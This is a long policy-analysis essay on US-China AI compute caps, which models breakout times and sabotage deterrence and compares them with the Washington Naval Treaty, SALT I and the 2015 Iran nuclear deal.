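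**Lower caps** slow a breakout, which reduces the need for intrusive inspections. In the table, with no sabotage threat, cutting the chance of successful cheating from 10 to 5 percent lowers the detection needed from 33 to 11 percent. A very strict limit might need few inspectors. Coe and Vaynman observe that the great powers between the world wars could have banned all motor vehicles, including civilian ones, and relied on spies to notice violations. The AI equivalent would be closing every large datacenter, a great loss to people who use AI for harmless work.

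Strict limits also increase the reward for cheating. Coe and Vaynman point out that a ban on nuclear weapons needs closer monitoring than a limit of a hundred, because the first few secret weapons would matter more. Similarly, one hidden advanced model could matter a great deal if everyone else had only weak AI. If G rose from 50 to 80 under the lower cap, the detection needed would go back up from 11 to 26 percent, still below the original 33 percent but with much of the benefit lost.

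**Longer margins for everyone** would make an unequal agreement safer without equalising it. If a lower limit tripled both breakout times in the earlier comparison, China's margin against an American breakout would rise from two months to 26, and the United States' margin against a Chinese one would rise from 22 months to about 85. The gap between the two margins would widen, but China would have more than two years to respond.

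It would still need a worthwhile response. Gan estimates that a state with a seventh of its rival's compute would probably gain nothing by restarting its own programme. Daley suggests enhanced inspections and a loss of market access. Two years might also be enough time to organise sanctions or cut off supplies of new chips. These measures would hurt, but a government that expected superintelligence to solve its other problems might accept them, just as it might accept the punishment in a sabotage threat.

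Nuclear weapons may protect a state even without sabotage threats. James Fearon argues in Kreps and colleagues that even an AI able to do most human work would not make a disarming nuclear first strike reliable or defence against retaliation perfect, so no rival could safely invade a nuclear-armed state. If he is right, China could lose the AI race without being conquered, which makes unequal caps easier for it to accept even without sabotage. But Hendrycks and Khoja think superintelligence might undermine nuclear deterrence, and Mueller stresses that leaders will act on what they believe about such dangers, whether or not they are correct.

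**Equal margins** give the weaker state extra time and also help it keep the gap in capabilities small. IAPS argues that this gap is what matters, and that China is unlikely to lose its place as a great power if its AI always remains nearly as good as America's. A state with equal models and equal compute can limit the gap by restarting as soon as it detects a breakout. If detection takes six months, it stays about six months behind. With a seventh of the compute, it would progress only about 38 percent as fast by Gan's estimate, and would be the equivalent of almost ten months behind one year after the breakout and 17 months behind after two years. The state with fewer chips therefore has a stronger reason to insist on parity without sabotage than with it.

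## How large a compute gap sabotage could offset

Sabotage can make up for a shortage of chips only if it delays the leading state more than the leader's counter-attack delays the weaker one. Whether sabotage would offset the shortage depends on how far behind the weaker state starts, how long an attack would delay each side, and how quickly each could replace what it lost.

### How the delays add up

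In a hypothetical case, State A abandons an agreement and needs 12 months to reach the forbidden level of AI. State B has fewer chips and would need 24 months. B notices after three months and starts its own effort, so it finishes in month 27, 15 months after A.

If B also sabotages A's project and sets it back 24 months, A finishes in month 36 and B leads by nine months. But A has just as much reason to attack B. If A also sets B back 24 months, B finishes in month 51 and A again leads by 15 months.

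| | A finishes | B finishes | A's lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| No sabotage | Month 12 | Month 27 | 15 months |
| B delays A by 24 months | Month 36 | Month 27 | −9 months |
| Each delays the other by 24 months | Month 36 | Month 51 | 15 months |

In general,

A's lead = (t + b − a) − (d_A − d_B)

where a and b are the months that A and B need, t is the time B takes to notice, and d_A and d_B are the delays that A and B suffer. In this case, B has to cause at least 15 months more delay than it suffers just to draw level. It also has to act before month 12, because sabotage comes too late once the project has finished.

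If sabotage delays both projects equally, B stays as far behind as before. The delay could still be useful, since *Against racing to AGI* (2025) points out that mutual deterrence slows both sides' AI development, and two governments could use two extra years for safety research or talks. But sabotage offsets B's disadvantage only if it delays the leader more than B, or if it stops both projects for good. Stopping a project for good would take a long run of successful attacks. If each attack caused a 24-month delay and had an 80 percent chance of working, the chance of five successes in a row would be about 33 percent.

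Equal damage to chips could even leave B further behind. In Gan's model, the pace of research rises with the square root of compute, so a state that loses three quarters of its chips works half as fast. Suppose both sides lose that share in month 3 and can't replace it. A's remaining nine months of work take 18, so A finishes in month 21. B's remaining 24 months of work take 48, so B finishes in month 51, and the gap doubles from 15 months to 30.

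### From months to chips

The same square-root rule converts a delay into a compute gap. If both states start with equally good models, and B needs 24 months while A needs 12, then B has a quarter of A's chips. The AI Futures Project expects compute to matter more, and estimates that ten times the compute makes research about five times as fast. The table shows the largest gap that sabotage could offset under each assumption, if A needs 12 months and B notices after three months.

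| Delay to A minus delay to B | Largest gap offset, square-root rule | Largest gap offset, AI Futures Project's estimate |
|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 1.6 to 1 | 1.4 to 1 |
| 12 months | 3.1 to 1 | 2.2 to 1 |
| 24 months | 7.6 to 1 | 4.3 to 1 |
| 36 months | 14 to 1 | 6.6 to 1 |

To offset the present gap of about seven to one, China would need to delay an American project by 23 months more than the United States delayed a Chinese one, or 38 months more on the steeper estimate. The requirement may be smaller, since *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China*, an essay on the blog Astral Codex Ten, equates a tenfold compute advantage with a lead of only one to two years. All of these conversions assume that research is a smooth function of compute, which nobody has checked near superintelligence.

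A stricter limit on AI could make it harder for B to offset A's lead through sabotage. If the limit doubled both breakout times, to 24 and 48 months, A's lead without sabotage would grow from 15 months to 27, and the same attack would close a smaller share of it. B would still be safer overall, because it would have 21 months to respond after noticing A's dash, instead of nine.

### When a dash stops being attractive

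B would prefer that A never started. Let W be what A gains from a successful dash and C what it loses if someone stops it, both measured against staying in the agreement. If the chance of being stopped is p, A expects to gain (1 − p)W and to lose pC. The dash is unattractive when

p ≥ W / (W + C)

If W is 9 and C is 1, A has to expect at least a 90 percent chance of being stopped. If C rises to 3, 75 percent is enough.

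Those figures are hard to reach. To stop a dash, B has to notice it in time, decide to act, and do enough damage. If each step had a 90 percent chance, all three together would have a 73 percent chance, which is too low in both cases.

Nuclear deterrence works with much worse odds because the loss is so much larger. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* derives a threshold for a nuclear first strike: the strike is worthwhile only if its value exceeds

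[I + (1 − π)D] / π

where π is the chance that it destroys the enemy's weapons, D is the cost of nuclear war and I is a cost the attacker pays either way. With I at zero, this is the same condition as the one above, with D in place of C. If nuclear war would cost a hundred times what a successful strike is worth, a 1 percent chance of failure is enough to deter it. A state that relies on sabotage has no such margin for error unless its threat puts much more than the AI project at risk.

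Some versions of the threat raise C. In the argument for MAIM as IAPS restates it, the United States backs down because it will not risk a third world war, so C includes the danger of that war. If that raised C to 81, a 10 percent chance would deter A. MIRI's critique notes that the top of MAIM's escalation ladder, attacks on assets unrelated to AI, is punishment rather than denial. But A may doubt that B would start a wider war over a training run, so a bigger threat probably lowers p as it raises C.

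W is also uncertain. MIRI's critique calls the gains from superintelligence "notably amorphous", and a government has to guess at them before anyone has built it. *Exploring the Implications of Military Artificial Intelligence for Deterrence* (Lonergan 2025) finds a great deal of hype in claims that military AI will transform deterrence, and cites Hendrycks and colleagues' argument as a prime example. If leaders shared that view and put both W and C at 3, a 50 percent chance of being stopped would be enough to deter them. Leaders who doubt superintelligence are easy to deter, but they are also unlikely to attempt a dash.

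The condition also assumes that A is safe if it complies. If B mistakenly attacks a compliant A with probability r, compliance is worth less to A and the threshold rises to (W + rC) / (W + C). For example, if W = 9, C = 3 and r = 20 percent, the threshold rises from 75 to 80 percent.

### Whether halting costs as much as being sabotaged

Rehman and colleagues at RAND object that a state loses its programme whether it halts or a rival attacks, which amounts to saying that C is close to zero. The threshold is then W/W, or 100 percent, so the dash is worth trying unless sabotage is certain.

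Hendrycks and Khoja don't really dispute this for a state that will pursue superintelligence no matter what, but they expect threats to make it spend heavily on protection. The state pays for that protection whether or not its dash succeeds, so if the cost is k, the threshold becomes (W − k) / (W + C). With W at 9, C at zero and k at 1, the threshold falls from 100 percent to 89. That helps, but a state facing an 80 percent chance of sabotage would still go ahead.

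The objection is strongest against a threat that stands alone or backs a total halt. A state that has already closed its datacenters has little left for an attacker to destroy. An agreement that leaves valuable AI running raises C, the loss from a failed dash. Suppose a failed dash loses a state 1 unit directly and puts permitted AI worth 2 more units at risk. C is then 3 instead of 1, and the chance of being stopped needed to deter the dash falls from 90 to 75 percent.

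The Carnegie Endowment (2026) estimates that opening an illustrative 100-megawatt American datacenter a year late would cost more than $500 million over its lifetime. If losses grew in proportion, losing 10 gigawatts of capacity for a year would cost owners over $50 billion, excluding rebuilding costs and customers' losses.

The response also has to take away the cheat's permitted AI. If saboteurs only spoil the forbidden training run, the cheat can return to its permitted work, having lost little else. It loses more if it forfeits its licence to operate large datacenters, as it could under the draft by Scher and colleagues. That penalty can be imposed without an attack, but only if there is a way to make the cheat obey.

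Under unequal caps, the country with more chips is easier to deter. Suppose the value of permitted AI is proportional to a country's chips, and the United States has 2 units at risk. With a seventh of the chips, China would have about 0.3. If both would gain 9 from a successful dash, then to be deterred, the United States needs to expect a 75 percent chance of being stopped, and China about 87 percent. From Beijing's perspective, this supports unequal caps. Washington would conclude that they make the United States less secure, and might ask for closer inspection of China than it accepts for itself.

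Negotiators can raise C only so far in this way. If the permitted AI is better, a cheater starts closer to the forbidden level, so the other side has less time to notice and p falls. The government that has to respond also has more to lose in a counter-attack, which is the difficulty Davidson raises about MACD. A moderately permissive agreement may deter cheating better than a total halt or a very permissive agreement, but nobody has measured W or C well enough to say how permissive it should be.

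### A model of attacks on compute

Most of the debate about MAIM concerns whether a government would dare to attack. In *Can the U.S. and China Deny AI?*, Felix Choussat (2026) examines what an attack would achieve, and the results are discouraging for MAIM. Choussat now works at the Center for AI Safety, which Hendrycks directs, so these findings do not come from an opponent of the idea.

The model estimates how long physical attacks on compute would delay superintelligence:

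1. It sets a target in "effective" compute, a measure that counts better algorithms as if they were extra chips. If a new method halves the computation needed for a given result, effective compute doubles. The targets correspond to the AI Futures Project's benchmarks for a superhuman AI researcher and for superintelligence.
2. It projects how much compute each country will have, from a published forecast of global growth and Epoch AI's data on large clusters. China starts with about 14 percent of the world total. Choussat lowers this to 9 percent by the time of an attack, on the assumption that the United States will have partly closed off imports, smuggling and remote access.
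3. It uses the AI Futures Project's model of software progress to work out how fast algorithms improve with that much compute.
4. It removes some of the compute and measures how much later the country reaches the target.

Choussat varies how much compute an attack destroys, whether it also hits chip production, whether it happens once or continues, and whether the defender pools the remaining compute.

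| Attack | Result |
|---|---|
| Largest datacenters only, destroying 50 to 90 percent of compute | Very little delay, because new chips soon replace the losses |
| Chip production only | A peak delay nearly ten times as long, but only if the attack comes early |
| Datacenters and chip production together | A similar peak, which stays available for longer |
| The same, then 90 percent of all new compute every month | Much more effective, with no end to the fighting |

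Attacks on datacenters do poorly because, on current trends, each year adds more compute than the year before, so even a country that loses 90 percent of its chips recovers most of the loss fairly soon. Attacks on chip production avoid this problem at first, when most of the chips that will matter have yet to be made, but they lose their effect as those chips reach datacenters. By the time a government had convincing evidence that its rival was close to superintelligence, most of the chips the rival needed would already be running.

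No scenario produces a delay of more than three years if the attack comes in the last year before superintelligence. Choussat suggests thinking of physical sabotage in general as causing a delay of between one and five years. Both algorithms and chips limit the delay, since an attack can't undo researchers' existing discoveries or stop them from experimenting on the surviving hardware.

A three-year delay would offset a sevenfold compute gap under the square-root rule and fall just short on the AI Futures Project's estimate, provided that the leader did nothing in return. Choussat's figures also assume that the defender's government keeps racing despite the attack and spends whatever it takes to keep construction on the original schedule. This assumption matters a great deal for an agreement. Choussat acknowledges that investors and insurers would probably avoid new datacenters that might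 be bombed, and that the government might not make up the money. A defender that lost the will or the funding to keep building would be delayed for longer than Choussat estimates.

The model also covers only physical attacks on compute. Choussat thinks cyberattacks or economic sanctions might deter well enough on their own, but notes that nobody knows how efficient they would be either.

### Pooling the surviving chips

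After an attack, the government could pool the surviving chips. Choussat assumes that the government gives the leading laboratory 90 percent of the surviving compute and of all later additions, and that the laboratory stops serving customers and uses all its compute for research.

That nearly cancels the delay from a combined attack on datacenters and chip production. If the leading laboratory had 20 percent of the country's compute, an attack destroyed 60 percent of the total, and the laboratory then received 90 percent of the remainder, it would have 36 percent of the original stock, almost twice what it started with. If the attack destroyed 90 percent, the laboratory would have 9 percent, a bit less than half of what it started with. Choussat concludes that a weak attack could speed up the project it was meant to stop. For example, a Chinese blockade of Taiwan might alarm Washington into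 giving the leading American laboratory more compute than it would otherwise have had.

However, a government can pool its chips only once. A state that abandons an agreement and puts all its compute into one forbidden project, as assumed in the breakout times above, has no reserve of idle chips left to bring in after an attack. The offset should therefore be much smaller in a deliberate breakout than in the commercial race that Choussat models. This is an inference, since the model does not cover deliberate breakouts. China may use up its reserve sooner anyway. *Securing the AGI Laurel*, a paper from the Washington research institute CSIS, predicts that Beijing will gather its chips into clusters of 100,000 or more so that at least one Chinese laboratory can come close to the American ones.

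### Why China's threat is weaker

Choussat considers an American attack very difficult and a Chinese one almost infeasible. China would have to destroy far more sites than the United States would, several dozen even on a conservative count, with armed forces that are less able to operate far from home. China also depends so heavily on American-designed chips, both legally imported and smuggled, that an attack on America's chip supply would seriously damage its own. The United States would also probably retaliate in proportion.

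Replacing the losses would also take China longer. The AI Futures Project thinks China may be able to make significant numbers of chips by itself in the early 2030s if the United States keeps enforcing its sanctions poorly, but perhaps not until the late 2030s if enforcement becomes strict and extends to key equipment. Only one company, in the Netherlands, has ever built the most advanced lithography machines.

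In the invented case, suppose B delays A by 12 months and A retaliates by delaying B by 36. A then finishes in month 24 and B in month 63. B is 39 months behind instead of 15, and it has attacked a nuclear power.

The Chinese threat still has some value. A government that feared subjugation might accept falling further behind in exchange for a year in which to find allies or improve its nuclear forces. But diplomacy would be harder during that year. Choussat points out that an attack shows the victim that its rival is dangerous, so if the victim wins anyway, it has less reason to be generous. The victim would also move its projects into hardened military sites and give priority to AI that could defeat the attacker, which would make careful safety work harder.

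Delay also weakens deterrence. The threshold of W/(W + C) treats a project that someone stops as finished for good, whereas in Choussat's model a determined state eventually succeeds. Let q be the chance that a sabotaged project still wins in the end. The dash is then unattractive only if

p ≥ W / [(1 − q)W + C]

With W at 9 and C at 3, a q of 25 percent raises the threshold from 75 to 92 percent. If q reaches one in three, the state is no worse off for trying even if sabotage is certain, and above that it would choose to try. The weaker state therefore needs a way to keep a damaged project from recovering.

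### If an agreement controls replacement chips

An agreement could restrict a state's access to replacement chips. Scher and colleagues would let the council limit chip production to replacements and modest growth, and in Plan A the two governments jointly decide who may buy new chips. A state that broke out of the agreement could then lose its right to buy chips just as it lost its datacenters. Choussat does not model this, so the effect on the delays is an inference.

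In the earlier example, state A has nine months of work left in month 3. The table covers the case where B then destroys part of A's chip stock. It uses Gan's square-root rule to compare what happens if A gets no new chips with what happens if its stock doubles every six months, the growth rate Gan assumes.

| Share of A's chips destroyed | Delay with no replacements | Delay if the stock doubles every six months |
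|---|---|---|
| 50 percent | 4 months | 2 months |
| 90 percent | 19 months | 10 months |
| 99 percent | 81 months | 24 months |

Control of supply makes much more difference after a very destructive attack than after a modest one, because more chips survive a modest attack and keep working. The table probably overstates the longest delays, because it ignores algorithmic improvements beyond those the square-root rule allows for.

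If both sides lose their chips and neither can replace them, the longer delays don't help B, as the earlier case with three quarters destroyed showed. A rule that treats the two sides differently according to who cheated could help. Suppose each side loses 90 percent of its chips in month 3, after which A can buy none, while suppliers rebuild B's stock, doubling it every six months. A finishes after about 31 months and B after about 32, so A's 15-month lead shrinks to about one month even though the attacks were equally destructive. B might not need to finish its dash, since it could use the time to bring in other countries.

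Supply controls also avoid a dilemma that Choussat describes. Attacks on chip production work best early, when there is little evidence of danger to justify them. An agreement restricts production early by consent, without anyone having to show that a dash has begun. If a dash began later, the cheat would have fewer chips installed and on order than Choussat projects, which is part of what an early attack could achieve.

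All this depends on whether the suppliers would refuse to sell. A country that cheated could seize any chip factories on its own territory or use a hidden stockpile. Most of the advanced chips and machines also come from American companies or from allies that Washington can pressure, which is how it restricts Chinese imports today. An embargo would probably hold for several years if China broke out, but if the United States did, China would need Taiwanese and Dutch companies to turn away their largest market while the American government insisted that they deliver.

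Chinese negotiators who planned to rely on sabotage would therefore also have to bargain over chip production. They could ask for inspectors in the factories, a Chinese veto over new deliveries, or, as Kokotajlo proposes, chips that stop working without a Chinese code. Any of these would slow an American recovery more than a promise to leave American datacenters undefended, and China could keep them without first winning a military exchange.

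## Unequal limits and military threats in past arms agreements

No government has signed a compute cap yet, but several have signed arms agreements that left a rival with more weapons. Japan accepted a smaller battle fleet than the United States and Britain in 1922, and the United States accepted fewer missile launchers than the Soviet Union in 1972. Iran agreed in 2015 to limit its nuclear programme while Israel and the United States remained able to attack it. If vulnerability to attack makes states accept unequal limits, there should be some sign of it in these cases.

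### The Washington Naval Treaty

After the First World War, the United States, Britain and Japan were building battleships faster than they could easily afford. At a conference in Washington, they agreed with France and Italy to scrap many of their capital ships (battleships and battlecruisers) and cap the rest. The treaty, reprinted in *Conference on the Limitation of Armament* (Foreign Relations of the United States, 1922), allowed the United States and the British Empire 525,000 tons of capital ships each and Japan 315,000, a ratio of 5:5:3. Aircraft carrier limits followed the same ratio.

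According to the encyclopedia article *Washington Naval Treaty*, Japan's admirals had wanted a fleet 70 percent as large as America's, which their doctrine required as the minimum for winning a war. They assumed that an attacking fleet needed about 1.5 times the defender's strength. The American fleet would be 1.43 times as strong as Japan's under a 70 percent ratio, but 1.67 times as strong under the treaty's 60 percent ratio.

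Article XIX of the treaty partly offset Japan's lower ratio. It prohibited building or improving fortifications and naval bases on many Pacific islands. The United States accepted this restriction in the Philippines, Guam and the Aleutians, but not in Hawaii. Britain accepted it in Hong Kong, and Japan accepted it in Formosa, the Kuriles and several other island groups, but not in its home islands. The National WWII Museum's *The Washington Naval Conference of 1921-22* describes the American and British pledge as what Japan received in return for the lower ratio.

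A fleet that crossed the Pacific without a good base at the far end would have had nowhere nearby to refuel or repair damaged ships. In rough terms, if this had reduced American fighting strength by one seventh, from 525,000 tons to 450,000, Japan's 315,000 tons would have been enough to restore the 70 percent ratio that the admirals wanted.

The stronger powers therefore limited their own reach in exchange for the unequal limits. The United States gave up some of its ability to bring its fleet to Japan, while Japan gained no new means of attacking that fleet. The argument for unequal compute caps reverses this arrangement, because China would accept fewer chips in exchange for being able to damage American projects.

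There is good evidence that Tokyo saw the two terms as a trade. In a telegram that American codebreakers read, it instructed Japan's delegates to seek a freeze on Pacific defences if they had to settle for 60 percent. But Japan had other reasons to sign. Its navy was consuming about a third of the national budget. American shipyards could have built far more ships than Japan's if the race had continued, so Japan's navy minister, Kato Tomosaburo, could expect a worse ratio without a treaty.

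An AI agreement could try a similar trade. A large stock of chips is most threatening when a government can pool it in one project, so the United States might keep its chips but accept a limit on how many it could link together. If no American project could use more than twice China's total compute, an American breakout that would take 12 months with seven times China's compute would take about 22 months under Gan's square-root rule.

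That would help China only if the limit were slow to undo. The United States would have needed years to turn Guam into a major fleet base, and Japan would have noticed the construction. But a government that had abandoned an AI agreement might reconnect its datacenters in weeks, so the limit would have to cover something that takes longer to build, such as the power supply and network links for a single giant project.

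Civilian ships were also easier to distinguish from military ships than civilian chips would be from military chips. The treaty prohibited peacetime preparations for converting merchant ships into warships, except for strengthening their decks to carry guns of up to six-inch caliber. A commercial datacenter, by contrast, can train a forbidden model with little conversion.

### Why Japan left the naval treaty

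The treaty was unpopular with much of the Japanese navy and with increasingly active ultranationalist groups. Both distrusted the politicians who had accepted the ratio. The dispute grew worse after 1930, when another treaty, signed in London, extended limits to cruisers, destroyers and submarines. The Washington treaty had limited the size of cruisers but not their number, and the navies had built more of them in response.

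In December 1934 Japan gave the required two years' notice that it would leave the Washington Naval Treaty. At the talks that followed, it demanded the same upper limit for all the leading navies. Britain and the United States refused, and Japan walked out in January 1936.

The Pacific bases were still weak when this happened. In 1939, more than two years after the treaty expired, the US Congress refused to pay for harbour work at Guam. Japan therefore still had the protection it received in exchange for a smaller fleet, but had come to see the smaller fleet as intolerable.

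This could mean that nationalists objected to the inequality itself, however safe Japan was. It could also mean that Japan's aims had changed. A ratio adequate for defending the home islands was less attractive to a government that had seized Manchuria in 1931 and wanted freedom to expand further. Both explanations are probably partly true, and both are problems for unequal compute caps. Even if a threat of sabotage reassured China's present leaders, their successors might want AI for purposes that sabotage could not serve, or might resent having less of it.

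The treaty at least collapsed slowly. Japan laid down the giant battleship *Yamato* in 1937 and commissioned it in December 1941, seven years after giving notice that it would withdraw. The United States used much of that time to expand its own fleet. A state that left an AI agreement might give its rivals only months to respond.

### SALT I and the ABM Treaty

By 1972 the United States and the Soviet Union could each devastate the other even after suffering a surprise attack. The first round of the Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT I) produced two agreements. The Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty allowed each country only two defended sites, with 100 interceptors at each, which left both countries open to nuclear attack. The Interim Agreement froze the number of missile launchers at unequal levels for five years.

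The missile figures in the table come from the text and official commentary in the Aerospace Corporation's *Interim Agreement* (2021). The bomber figures come from *Special SALT Briefing Notes* (1972), by the office of Henry Kissinger, President Nixon's national security adviser, who had led much of the negotiation.

| Launchers in 1972 | United States | Soviet Union |
|---|---|---|
| Land-based intercontinental missiles | 1,054 | 1,618 |
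| Submarine-launched missiles | 656 | 740 |
| Total missile launchers | 1,710 | 2,358 |
| Heavy bombers (not limited) | about 450 | about 190 |
| Total including bombers | about 2,160 | about 2,548 |

The Soviet missile figures include launchers under construction. Either side could add submarine launchers, up to 710 for the United States and 950 for the Soviet Union, but only by retiring an equal number of older launchers. The Soviet Union had 38 percent more missile launchers than the United States, or 18 percent more if bombers are counted as launchers.

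The United States had more warheads because it was ahead in fitting several to one missile and aiming each at a different target. Its programme to do this with the Minuteman, its main land-based missile, would raise that force's warheads from about 1,100 to 2,100. American missiles were also more accurate, and American submarines were quieter. Kissinger's office gave the American lead in warheads as a reason the two sides had not agreed to reduce their forces to common levels.

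But it defended the deal mainly by arguing that the United States would have been worse off without one. The Pentagon had no plans to build more land-based launchers and could not have competed in missile numbers before 1978. The Soviets were building eight or nine missile submarines a year and could have had 80 to 85 modern ones within five years, instead of the 62 the agreement allowed. Japan had faced a similar choice in 1922. Both governments accepted lower numbers than a rival partly because they expected a larger gap if the talks failed.

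Vulnerability did make the gap less dangerous. If half of the American missile submarines had been at sea when a war began, they would have carried about 330 missiles. The Soviets could not find these submarines, so extra land-based launchers could not have destroyed them. The ABM Treaty ensured that most of the surviving missiles would get through. Kissinger's office called limits on Soviet defences "critically important" for this reason.

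But the American government was willing to stay vulnerable only as long as the threat to its own missiles remained under control. During the talks, its delegation formally warned that failure to reach a fuller agreement on offensive weapons within five years could justify leaving the ABM Treaty. The United States left the treaty in 2002, according to the Arms Control Association's *Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT I)*. A promise not to harden datacenters might similarly last only as long as both governments were satisfied with the terms that came with it.

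### The Jackson amendment and Vladivostok

Senator Henry Jackson, a Democrat from Washington State, objected that the Interim Agreement left the United States with a four-to-one disadvantage in missile payload. In *Backchannel Message From the President’s Assistant for National Security Affairs (Kissinger)*, Kissinger called this "absurd" because the Soviet advantage would have grown without a deal. He wanted the administration's defenders to ask which programme of Jackson's would have changed the numbers within five years.

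Jackson could not stop the agreement, so he tried to influence the next one. His amendment, which Michael Krepon describes in Arms Control Wonk's *The Jackson Amendment* (2009), urged the president to seek a future treaty that would not hold American intercontinental forces below the Soviet limits. The Senate passed it by 56 votes to 35 in September 1972. Only two senators had opposed the SALT I agreements. American politicians were evidently willing to accept unequal numbers for five years, but most did not want a permanent treaty on those terms.

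Jackson's definition of equality changed during the debate. Early in August he asked for equal numbers of land-based and sea-based missiles. Later that month he wanted equal numbers of launchers, with an allowance for throw-weight (the load a missile can carry), and in September he included bombers. He was firmer about the offsets the administration relied on, saying that in a permanent treaty "technology cannot substitute for numbers" (Congressional Record, 1972).

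In October 1974, the Soviet leader, Leonid Brezhnev, proposed a limit of 2,400 launchers for the Soviet Union and 2,200 for the United States, according to *SALT II*, the Pentagon's official history by the OSD Historical Office. The difference would compensate the Soviets for British and French missiles. Kissinger told President Ford that the extra 200 launchers would give the Soviet Union no meaningful strategic advantage. He still advised Ford to insist on equality because of the likely political reaction at home, where a new treaty would need a two-thirds vote in the Senate.

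Ford and Brezhnev met at Vladivostok in November 1974 and agreed on 2,400 launchers each, of which 1,320 could be missiles with multiple warheads. In their joint statement, they based the coming treaty on "equality and equal security" (Ford Library, 1974). The United States planned to have only 1,976 launchers, so it had won the right to 424 that it did not intend to build. Kissinger had considered even 2,200 expensive and unnecessary.

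The argument continued even with equal ceilings. When the Carter administration signed the full SALT II treaty in 1979, opponents claimed that it still failed Jackson's standard, as the American Archive of Public Broadcasting's *The United States and SALT* (1979) shows. The Senate never ratified the treaty. The demand for parity persisted even though mutual vulnerability had been in place throughout.

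The demand reflected military concerns as well as appearances. James Schlesinger, the defense secretary, distinguished between a balance of arms, which called for equal totals, and stability, which depended on whether either side could profit by striking first. He worried mainly about stability. Soviet missiles could carry much heavier loads, and he calculated that improved accuracy would eventually let them destroy 90 percent of the Minuteman force. Kissinger and William Colby, the CIA director, replied that submarines and bombers would survive and could retaliate. The Vladivostok terms equalised launchers but did not limit payload. Schlesinger accepted them because the United States remained free to increase its own payload.

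### What carries over from missiles to chips

American acceptance of fewer launchers is weak evidence that China would accept fewer chips. A larger stock of chips directly weakens a rival's threat of sabotage because it shortens breakout time, while a larger missile force does little to weaken a rival's threat to retaliate with submarines. A saboteur also has to act before a project succeeds, on evidence that may be wrong, whereas a nuclear power can wait until it has been attacked.

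Daley also points out that some nuclear agreements rested partly on both sides accepting parity and mutual vulnerability, whereas an AI race that promised the winner a lasting monopoly might offer no such basis for restraint. A few hundred more launchers could not have given the Soviet Union a monopoly on nuclear weapons.

In SALT I, the United States also accepted a freeze that left it with fewer launchers than the Soviet Union, because it led in warheads and accuracy. But the agreement let both sides modernise their missiles, so the Soviet Union could work on catching up. China would face the same danger if it relied on its ability to sabotage American projects and accepted fewer chips. The agreement would fix the compute gap, while China might lose its ability to sabotage as American security improved. A short term would limit the damage, as SALT I's five-year limit did for the United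 States. China could also ask for its share of chips to rise automatically if the United States hardened its datacenters.

Counting launchers was comparatively easy. A missile silo is large, stays in one place and has one purpose, so satellites could do most of the counting. Each side promised not to interfere with the other's satellites or deliberately conceal its own forces. Negotiators left out some of what was hard to monitor. The United States wanted to ban mobile land-based missiles because they were hard to verify, but it dropped the demand to get the agreement signed. Large datacenters are visible too, but a single one may serve several purposes.

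Even an accurate count of launchers could give a misleading picture of a country's forces. The Soviet SS-17 and SS-19 missiles carried twice the load of the older SS-11, and the SS-19 could fit in the SS-11's silos, so the Soviet force became more dangerous while the number of launchers stayed the same. The two sides had agreed not to enlarge silos by more than 10 to 15 percent, but the Soviets had refused to agree on a definition of a heavy missile. An AI agreement that counted chips without regard to performance would similarly encourage countries to replace their chips with more powerful ones.

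Schlesinger's distinction between balance and stability resembles the one between equal stocks of chips and equal breakout times. SALT negotiators ended up equalising the quantity that the public could understand and satellites could count, and AI negotiators would face similar pressure. The Senate might also reject equal breakout times, because they could leave the United States with fewer chips than China. Through Jackson's amendment, Congress told presidents not to accept such terms for missiles.

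Vladivostok does suggest a compromise. The United States cared more about having the legal right to match the Soviet Union's launchers than about having the launchers themselves. China might similarly accept an equal ceiling that it could not reach for some years, and if the ceiling matched the present American stock of compute, the United States would not have to dismantle anything. But China could eventually reach the ceiling. If its stock doubled every six months, as in Gan's model, that would take about 17 months, although export controls and slow domestic production would probably make it take much longer. If its models were then as good as American ones, its breakout time would fall from about 32 months to 12, the same as the American one. The SALT ceilings had a similar fault, since they gave both sides room to build more weapons.

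### The 2015 Iran deal

Iran was in a much weaker position than Japan or the United States had been. It had no nuclear weapons. It could threaten to punish the countries that threatened its nuclear programme, by firing missiles at them and disrupting oil shipments, but it could not disable their nuclear programmes.

Before the nuclear deal with Iran, the Stuxnet cyberattack damaged the country's centrifuges, the machines that enrich uranium, and assassins killed several Iranian scientists between 2010 and 2012. Israel openly discussed air strikes. Iran nevertheless roughly doubled its installed centrifuges between 2010 and 2013, to about 19,000. It then agreed to limits in return for relief from economic sanctions and American acceptance that it could continue some enrichment. The threat of force may have encouraged both sides to settle, but its effect is hard to separate from that of the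 sanctions, and sabotage alone had not stopped the programme from growing.

The deal, formally the Joint Comprehensive Plan of Action, was meant to keep Iran at least a year from having enough highly enriched uranium for one bomb, a target that some people now want to adapt for AI. It combined several limits:

- Iran could not enrich uranium above 3.67 percent or keep more than 300 kilograms of enriched material, for 15 years. A bomb typically needs uranium enriched to about 90 percent.
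- It could enrich with no more than 5,060 centrifuges, for ten years.
- Inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the United Nations nuclear watchdog, would monitor its declared sites closely. A dispute about access to any other site could last no more than 24 days.

If inspectors suspected a secret site as soon as work began, and Iran used the full 24 days, other governments would still have had about 11 months to respond. They could have restored sanctions or, if that failed, attacked. At this stage the possibility of force supported the agreement, which gave governments time to try other responses first.

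The United States, the stronger party, broke the arrangement. President Trump withdrew in May 2018 and restored sanctions, although the IAEA had repeatedly found that Iran was complying. He objected that the limits would expire and that the deal did not cover missiles. Iran could not make the United States return. It stayed within the limits for about a year, hoping that European governments would make up for the lost trade, and then began to exceed them in stages.

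In another act of sabotage in April 2021, an explosion cut off power to the enrichment plant at Natanz. Within days, Iran announced that it would enrich uranium to 60 percent, its highest level yet. It may have been planning to do so anyway, but the attack did not make it more cautious.

| Period | Estimated time to make enough uranium for one bomb |
|---|---|
| 2013, before the first interim deal | 2 to 3 months |
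| 2016, with the full deal in force | about 12 months |
| Early 2025 | less than two weeks |
| After the attacks of June 2025 | unknown |

These estimates do not include the time needed to turn the uranium into a weapon. The agreement added about nine months to Iran's breakout time without destroying a building. After the agreement broke down, Iran's centrifuges and stockpile erased that gain.

### The attacks of 2025 and the war of 2026

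By June 2025 Iran had about 440 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60 percent, enough for around ten bombs if enriched further. American intelligence officials had said in March that Iran was not building a weapon. Israel judged the danger differently and attacked on 13 June, two days before American and Iranian negotiators were due to meet again. The United States bombed Iran's three main nuclear sites on 22 June.

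Both governments acted because Iran's breakout time was short, not because they had proof that Iran had decided to build a bomb. A government watching a rival's AI project could also have to choose whether to act without proof of the rival's intentions.

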